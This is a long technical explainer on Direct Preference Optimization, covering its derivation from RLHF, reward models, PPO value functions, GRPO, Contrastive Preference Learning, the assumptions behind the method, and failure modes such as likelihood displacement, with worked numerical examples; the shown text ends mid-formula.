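# Direct Preference Optimization: how it works and when it improves an already capable model

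## Background: preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. It is used in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. RLHF trains a second network to score answers and then runs reinforcement learning against those scores. DPO starts from the same objective but needs only a classification loss on the pairs. The method spread quickly, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a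 variant.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, so the model amounts to a distribution over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning calls such a distribution a policy and writes it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

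$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Programs add log-probabilities because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Each extra token lowers the total, so a long answer tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

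Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to change a policy. It trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting the weights until those answers have a high log-probability. The loss treats every token of every training answer as correct, and Rafailov and colleagues give two cases where this is wrong. A coding assistant should recognize common programming mistakes so that it can fix them, but it should write code like the rare skilled programmers in its data rather than the average one. And if half of all people hold some misconception, the model should not repeat it in half of its answers.

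Cleaning the data helps, but someone still has to supply better answers than the model already writes, which is easy for a weak model and expensive for a strong one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people can often compare two answers more easily than experts can write a good one. A model can become better than its demonstrations, because it can average out the scattered mistakes of individual writers. But the SFT loss pulls the model towards the demonstrations even where the model was already better, and it has no term for answers the model should avoid.

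### From pairs to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers for the task. In the second, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each of many prompts, human annotators pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

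The annotator's pick is the chosen response, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_r$. Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce picks, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. With the strength written as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, this becomes

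$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about one judgement in four goes the other way. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability. Lambert stresses that only differences in score matter. The scores therefore have no absolute meaning, and an answer that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

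To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

over the pairs, most often in a single pass to avoid overfitting. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not.

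A model that assigns each answer one hidden score cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats two groups of annotators with opposite tastes as one group with noisy preferences. Lambert calls the formula, which DPO also uses, a useful approximation that often works well.

### Maximizing the reward: the KL penalty and PPO

The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy that maximizes

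$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence measures that movement: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy writes. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy now splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. If nothing has changed it is zero. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

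Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximize this objective directly, because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives between the weights and the score. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. An update then raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A token's advantage is how much better or worse it did than expected.

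Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this step, also limits each update. It divides a token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient. With the typical limit of 0.2, this happens to a token with a positive advantage when its probability has risen by 20%. PPO usually uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function.

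### The value function, and how its errors spread

A reward model scores a finished answer. PPO also needs to estimate which tokens earned that score, and it uses a value function to do so. The value function is a network, usually another copy of the language model, that estimates the total future reward from a partly written answer. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the probability that the policy, continuing from that point, gets the answer right. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a mathematics answer in which a correct step is followed by the false claim that "The only solution is x=0". The chance of success, measured by sampling many continuations, fell by 0.992 across that claim. An accurate value function would register the fall and attribute the failure to that step, but the one trained in the paper predicted a rise of 0.036.

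There are two basic ways to train a value function. One waits for the final outcome and moves every earlier estimate towards it. The other, bootstrapping, moves each estimate towards the next estimate. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates the difference with a drive home. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, sees rain on reaching the car and revises the total to 40, and in the end takes 43. Someone who waits for the outcome corrects the first guess towards 43, after arriving. Someone who bootstraps corrects it towards 40 while still in the car park. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$, reward $r_{t+1}$ and a discount $\gamma$ that language-model training normally sets to 1:

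$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

Learning can start before the outcome is known, and it often needs less data. The price is a target that may itself be wrong.

For example, suppose a value function has a single weight $w$ and assigns the value $w$ to one state and $2w$ to the next, with no reward in between. If $w$ starts at 10, the target for the first state is 20, so a step of size 0.1 raises $w$ to 11. This also raises the second state's value to 22, so the gap grows from 10 to 11 and the next step raises $w$ to 12.1. If training repeats this transition and never visits later states, $w$ grows without limit, even if every true value is zero. The same can happen with neural networks because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains, an update to one state's value can also shift the value that serves as its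 target. The "deadly triad" is the combination that makes such divergence possible: a function that generalizes between states, bootstrapping, and training on data that another policy produced.

PPO trains on answers that its own policy has only just written, so runaway values are not the main worry with language models. Bias is. PPO commonly blends the two kinds of target through a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the value function trains on the observed outcome alone, and below 1 its own predictions enter the target. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, examined runs on long mathematical answers in which PPO made the model worse, and traced the failure to two errors in the value function:

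- Following common practice, they had initialized it from a reward model. Reward models give low scores to unfinished text, which made early tokens look better than they were, and the policy drifted towards short answers.
- At the customary $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward loses 5% of its strength with every token on the way back, so that a hundred tokens from the end less than 1% remains.

With the value function pretrained on answers from a fixed policy and its $\lambda$ set to 1, the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

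Removing the bootstrapping does not guarantee good estimates, though. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, and their standard PPO value function still predicted the direction of change within an answer no better than chance. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that predictions stayed nearly flat while the real chance of success jumped. Part of their explanation is that every token in an answer has the same target, the final outcome, so the squared error penalizes any variation among the predictions within that answer.

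In Li and colleagues' experiments, PPO with such a value function still raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, from 42.78 to 70.15. This worked because at $\lambda = 1$ the value estimate serves only as a baseline. If a number subtracted from the reward depends only on the text so far, it doesn't change the average gradient, so a poor estimate makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. Even so, value errors have ruined whole PPO runs on long answers.

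### Checkable rewards and GRPO

A program can often check answers in mathematics and coding, which removes the need for a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of that check as the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and which is popular for this kind of training, also drops the learned value function. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and every token in an answer receives the same value. A prompt contributes nothing if all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong. GRPO saves the memory that a large value network would use, but, as Lambert notes, it often runs with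 far more samples per prompt. The policy must also keep generating new answers throughout training.

### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained. Answers from people, other models or an older version of the same model are off-policy. PPO and GRPO are derived for on-policy data, but real systems take several gradient steps on each batch and often generate text with slightly outdated weights. Lambert describes DPO as off-policy by default, since it normally trains on preference pairs from a fixed dataset.

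Preference pairs can be more or less on-policy, meaning written by the model being trained. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model writes both answers, so the pairs start on-policy and become less so as training changes the policy. They also expected people to reuse public datasets. Practice has since divided, according to Lambert. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included some of the model's own answers so that the loss would act on text the model tends to produce. Olmo 3, from the same institute, and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 were trained on chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The theory is that the quality gap between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

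### What "already strong" can mean

Whether DPO can improve an already strong model depends on what "strong" means, and the phrase covers three situations.

A model may already be better than the models that wrote its training responses. Imitating even the chosen responses would then make it worse, so anything useful in a preference pair has to come from the difference between the two responses.

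Further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the available good answers may no longer raise a model's scores, or may lower them. This can happen even when the model is still far weaker than the source of those answers, for instance when a small model has already trained on a large collection of a bigger model's output.

The starting model may also be already post-trained, meaning that it went through preference training or reinforcement learning before DPO. The reference model then normally comes from that earlier training, and DPO has to add something the earlier training missed. A model that has only been through SFT is not post-trained in this sense, even if it is stronger than its teachers.

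The original DPO experiments do not establish whether DPO improves a model that has already been post-trained. Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to six billion parameters, and their method starts from an SFT model or, if none is available, a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

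## Theory: why DPO needs no reward model and no value function

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning step from RLHF by solving its optimization problem in closed form. Under the KL-penalized objective, each reward function has exactly one best policy, and that policy and the reference model together determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. A loss that fits a reward to preference pairs can therefore fit the policy directly.

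### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that every answer $y$ has a known reward $r(x,y)$. The objective is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

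The next step is to turn this expression into a KL divergence. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The products don't sum to 1, so divide each by their total, $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

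Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. These sum to 2.79, so the best policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The answer with the highest reward goes from least likely to most likely, but the worst answer still has a probability of 0.18 because it started at 0.5.

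This closed form predates DPO. On its own, it is of little use for training because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as a function of its own best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

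In the example with three answers, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the corresponding reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.03, so the differences between the log-ratios equal the differences between the rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but differences. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the term cancels when one subtracts them:

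$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and maximizes the probability of the picks that annotators actually made. The loss, averaged over the pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

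The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is called the implicit reward. DPO does learn a reward model, but the same network is both the reward model and the policy. Lambert remarks in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that people often misunderstand this. After training, anyone who has kept the reference model can score a new answer by comparing its probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference model.

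Each pair needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. The two reference numbers never change, so a program can compute them before training starts. The policy doesn't have to generate any text.

### Which reward functions the log-ratio can express

A log-ratio of two distributions can't be positive for every answer, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. A reward function that gives 5 to every answer therefore can't be written as a log-ratio, so DPO might seem to rule out rewards that an ordinary reward model could learn.

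Rafailov and colleagues answer this by grouping equivalent reward functions, where two are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities and have the same best policy, so either can replace the other. For example, a constant reward of 5 doesn't have the required form, but it is equivalent to a constant reward of 0, which does, with $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

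The theorem applies to every group of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt $x$. If the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and $\beta$ is positive, each group contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting its $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the group gives this form. Only one such reward exists because two would differ by some $f(x)$, so one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and since both policies sum to 1, that factor must be 1. The theorem also holds for rankings of several answers under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry beyond pairs.

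The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. But the theorem allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, so it doesn't establish that a particular network can represent the required one, or that training will find it.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose that the two models assign the following log-probabilities to a pair, and that $\beta$ is 0.1:

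| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy after some training | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is the difference between the log-ratios, $1 - (-3) = 4$. Multiplying it by beta gives 0.4, so the modelled probability that an annotator picks the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$, and the loss is $-\log 0.599 = 0.513$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

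The reference model made the rejected answer about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one, and the policy has reversed that ratio. But the modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is only about 60%, because beta is 0.1, so a margin of 4 gives a reward gap of 0.4.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

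where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. A step of gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front sets the strength of both pushes. For the pair in the table, $\sigma(-0.3 - 0.1) = 0.401$, and multiplying by beta gives 0.040. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$, usually called the gradient weight, is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong pick. It was 0.5 at the start. With a margin of −4 it would be 0.599, and with a margin of 40 it would be 0.018, so that the pair would hardly affect training any more. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters: a simpler loss without it could make the model degenerate.

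If many annotators judge the same pair and disagree, their labels push the margin in opposite directions. The pushes balance when the modelled probability that each answer is preferred equals the share of annotators who picked it. At this beta, that happens at a margin of 4 if 59.9% of annotators prefer the same answer, and at a margin of 10 if 73% do, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.

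The loss depends on the two answers only through the margin. If training had lowered the log-probabilities to −45 and −47, the log-ratios would be −5 and −9, but the margin, the loss and the gradient weight would be the same. Such a fall in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, which the next section covers.

### The same loss, token by token

The derivation so far treats a whole answer as one action, whereas PPO updates token by token using a value function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that DPO's loss can also be derived by treating each token as a separate action with its own reward.

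The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the highest expected future reward from that state, after subtracting the KL penalty, and let $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ be the corresponding quantity once the model has picked $a_t$. The Bellman equation links each step to the one after it:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

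with $V^* = 0$ once the answer has ended. The best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

Reinforcement learning normally uses the Bellman equation to get from rewards to $Q^*$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues inverted it. Eliminating $Q^*$ from the two equations and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

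Now add up the rewards over a whole answer. Suppose it has three tokens, and the values before them are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The value terms contribute (0.5 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0) = 0.5. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting value survives:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

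The chosen and rejected answers have the same prompt, so they have the same starting value $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the result is again the DPO loss. The starting value $V^*(s_0)$ is equal to the earlier normalizing term, $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The equations also show that, at the optimum, beta times a single token's log-ratio equals $r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, which is the token's advantage. PPO needs a value function to estimate this quantity. The equations also imply that the logits of any language model, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, form an optimal Q-function for some reward. The proof works backwards from the last token and relies on the model never returning to an earlier state. This is true of text, which only grows, but the proof does not extend to sequential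 tasks in general.

### What happens to the value function

DPO trains the model only to predict which answer the annotator picked. The values cancel in the derivation of the loss, so DPO has no target like the one PPO's value function trains towards. The model's logits still imply values, which may be wrong, but no later update uses them as a target. This removes bootstrapping, one of the three parts of the deadly triad, so one value estimate cannot drive another upwards without limit.

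Rafailov and colleagues made a related argument about noise in actor-critic methods such as PPO, which train a policy alongside a value function. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but leaving it in can make the gradient very noisy. If two sampled answers score 10.2 and 9.8, training on the raw scores pushes both up by almost the same amount, and the informative difference of 0.4 is a small part of a large update. Subtracting a baseline of 10 leaves +0.2 and −0.2. RLHF systems have estimated the baseline with a learned value function, which can be hard to train, or with the score of one human-written answer, which is a rough estimate. The implicit reward needs no baseline because normalizing the policy's probabilities has already removed the common term.

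This argument gives a possible source of noise but no measurement of it, and reinforcement learning has changed since 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists several methods besides GRPO that don't use a learned value function. DPO still differs from them because it trains on recorded answers and never has to generate or score new ones.

The drawback of this saving is that DPO does not explore. Suppose both recorded answers to a mathematics problem use a clumsy method. PPO or GRPO may sample an answer that uses a better method and reinforce it because it earns a higher reward. DPO may also make the better method more likely, if what it learns from other pairs carries over, but it does not generate answers during training to test that method.

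DPO also doesn't reliably identify which tokens made an answer good or bad. A token's log-ratio equals its advantage only at the optimum, and a label constrains only totals over whole answers. In the worked pair, the loss would be the same whether the rejected answer's log-ratio of −3 came entirely from one false statement or from thirty tokens at −0.1 each. Within one update, every token of an answer also gets the same gradient weight, so any finer attribution has to come from patterns across many pairs.

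Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for such attribution in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and then received an offer of $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The two false details stood out, while the values of the other tokens changed little. Two more posts gave similar results. Three examples with planted errors can't establish how often this works, and the researchers call for a larger study. An invented salary that contradicts the post is also easier to spot than a false step in a proof, where PPO's value function failed in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

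Some systems improve a model's answers by searching for the partial answer with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated future value. With the inverted Bellman equation, that sum becomes beta times the log-probability of the partial answer under the best policy, minus a constant. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step, should then do the same job without a value function. The paper tested this on 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimization of the implicit reward. A larger model trained with PPO also did better with two beams and worse with more, so the gains are not specific to DPO. They are consistent with the Q-function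 interpretation but are not strong evidence for it.

### Contrastive Preference Learning: the same idea outside text

The values cancel only when both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. Comparisons of robot behaviour often meet neither condition. A person may compare two short clips that begin with the arm in different positions and stop before the task is complete, so both the starting and final values remain in the comparison.

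*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to avoid value learning in such tasks by changing the assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, two clips that never reach it are tied, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. The paper instead uses a regret model, in which people prefer the clip that falls less far short of optimal behaviour, meaning the one with the higher sum of optimal advantages.

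In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives a policy credit for staying random as well as for collecting reward, the optimal advantage of an action is $\alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on randomness. Substituting this into the regret model leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t \in \text{chosen}} \gamma^t \alpha \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \sum_{t \in \text{rejected}} \gamma^t \alpha \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

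Here $\gamma$ discounts later steps. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model and a flexible enough policy class, the policy that minimizes this loss is optimal. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action (a complete answer), both clips start from the same prompt, and the advantage includes the penalty for leaving the reference model.

The preference model here already contains advantages, so no values have to cancel. This makes judging harder, because the person comparing clips has to assess how promising each clip's final position is as well as what happened in the clip.

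Hejna and colleagues tested Contrastive Preference Learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The data came from mediocre policies, most with success rates between 34% and 60%. The main competitor learned a reward function and then trained value functions on it. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to the simulation's state, Contrastive Preference Learning outperformed the other methods on five of the six tasks. When the policies saw only camera images, it and the main competitor performed about equally well on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

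These tests favoured the method because the labels followed the regret model it assumes. The researchers computed the labels from the value estimates of an expert trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so labelling still required value learning. Several ways of computing the labels, all equivalent in theory, disagreed in practice. Experiments with 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping gave mixed results. The method scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the competitor with value functions on one dataset, and 48.3 against 71.6 on another. The researchers suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed preset rules instead of judging regret. A later paper, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, keeps the regret model but argues that existing methods often treat recorded behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it.

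### What the proofs assume

DPO requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they form a cycle, the loss can still have a minimum, but the policy at that minimum is optimal for scores that only approximate people's preferences.

Even when the model holds, the best policy may still favour the rejected answer. In the worked pair, the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 2 units higher than the chosen answer's. If only 52.5% of annotators prefer the chosen answer, the true reward gap is 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, the best policy therefore shifts the log-probability gap by only 1 unit towards the chosen answer, and the rejected answer stays more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. But the derivation above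 needs no such condition, and they acknowledge that the RLHF solution also favours the rejected answer in these cases, so the problem lies in the objective that both methods share.

The data also have to cover the relevant answers. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, where people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. The same is true of DPO if the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, since both policies and the reference model then have a margin of zero. The KL penalty in RLHF is averaged over answers the policy generates, so raising the third answer's probability to 0.8 would change it, whereas DPO's loss includes only the answers in the pairs. Hejna and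 colleagues deal with such ties by giving the rejected clip less weight, which favours behaviour that appears in the data.

The theorem on reward functions also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that if the network can't express the best policy, then even with unlimited clean labels, DPO settles on a compromise that depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

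The theory also requires training to reach the minimum of the loss. If each pair has a single label and no labels conflict, a sufficiently flexible policy can always lower the loss further by widening the margins, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. How far the policy then moves from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on beta.

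## How stable DPO training is and how it fails

DPO's reputation for stability rests on three separate claims, and only one of them has good support.

The DPO loss mostly falls smoothly during training, because DPO trains on fixed labels like an ordinary classifier and involves no bootstrapping.

Another claim is that DPO results vary little between random seeds and settings. There is little evidence about seeds. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, repeated their DPO runs with ten seeds and got nearly identical curves, but their policy chose among three actions and was not a language model. Settings clearly matter. Results depend on beta, and the first DPO run of the open model Instella-MoE failed.

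DPO training can make a model worse, and this is the risk that matters most to users. In one experiment, DPO training meant to strengthen refusals cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In another, answer quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the training data and then fell.

### Likelihood displacement

Two updates to the pair from the previous section show how a falling loss can hide a problem:

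| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 |
| Healthy update | −39 | −41 | 4 |
| Displaced update | −44 | −46 | 4 |

Both updates give a margin of 4, so at a beta of 0.1 both have a loss of 0.513. But the displaced update makes the chosen answer about 55 times less likely ($e^4$) and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely ($e^8$). Because probabilities sum to 1, other answers must have become more likely. An answer with a log-probability of −40 was already unlikely to appear word for word, so lowering its probability further does little harm in itself, and the damage depends on which answers become more likely.

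DPO can lower an answer it is trying to raise because both answers share the same weights. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step moves the weights along $g_c - g_r$, which changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

as Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and their product is 1.6, because the answers are similar. The chosen answer then changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8 although both answers have become less likely.

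Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and reproduced it in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained probability. When it was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens including "No" and "Never" gained probability.

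They explain this by how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the vectors differed only in one coordinate, which measured negativity and was 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes", training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would move the state by 2 − 3 = −1 along that coordinate. The score of "Never" would fall by 3 and that of "No" by 2, while that of "Yes" would rise by 2. In the experiments, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" also raised the probability of "Yes".

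For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that needs only one pass through the model. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

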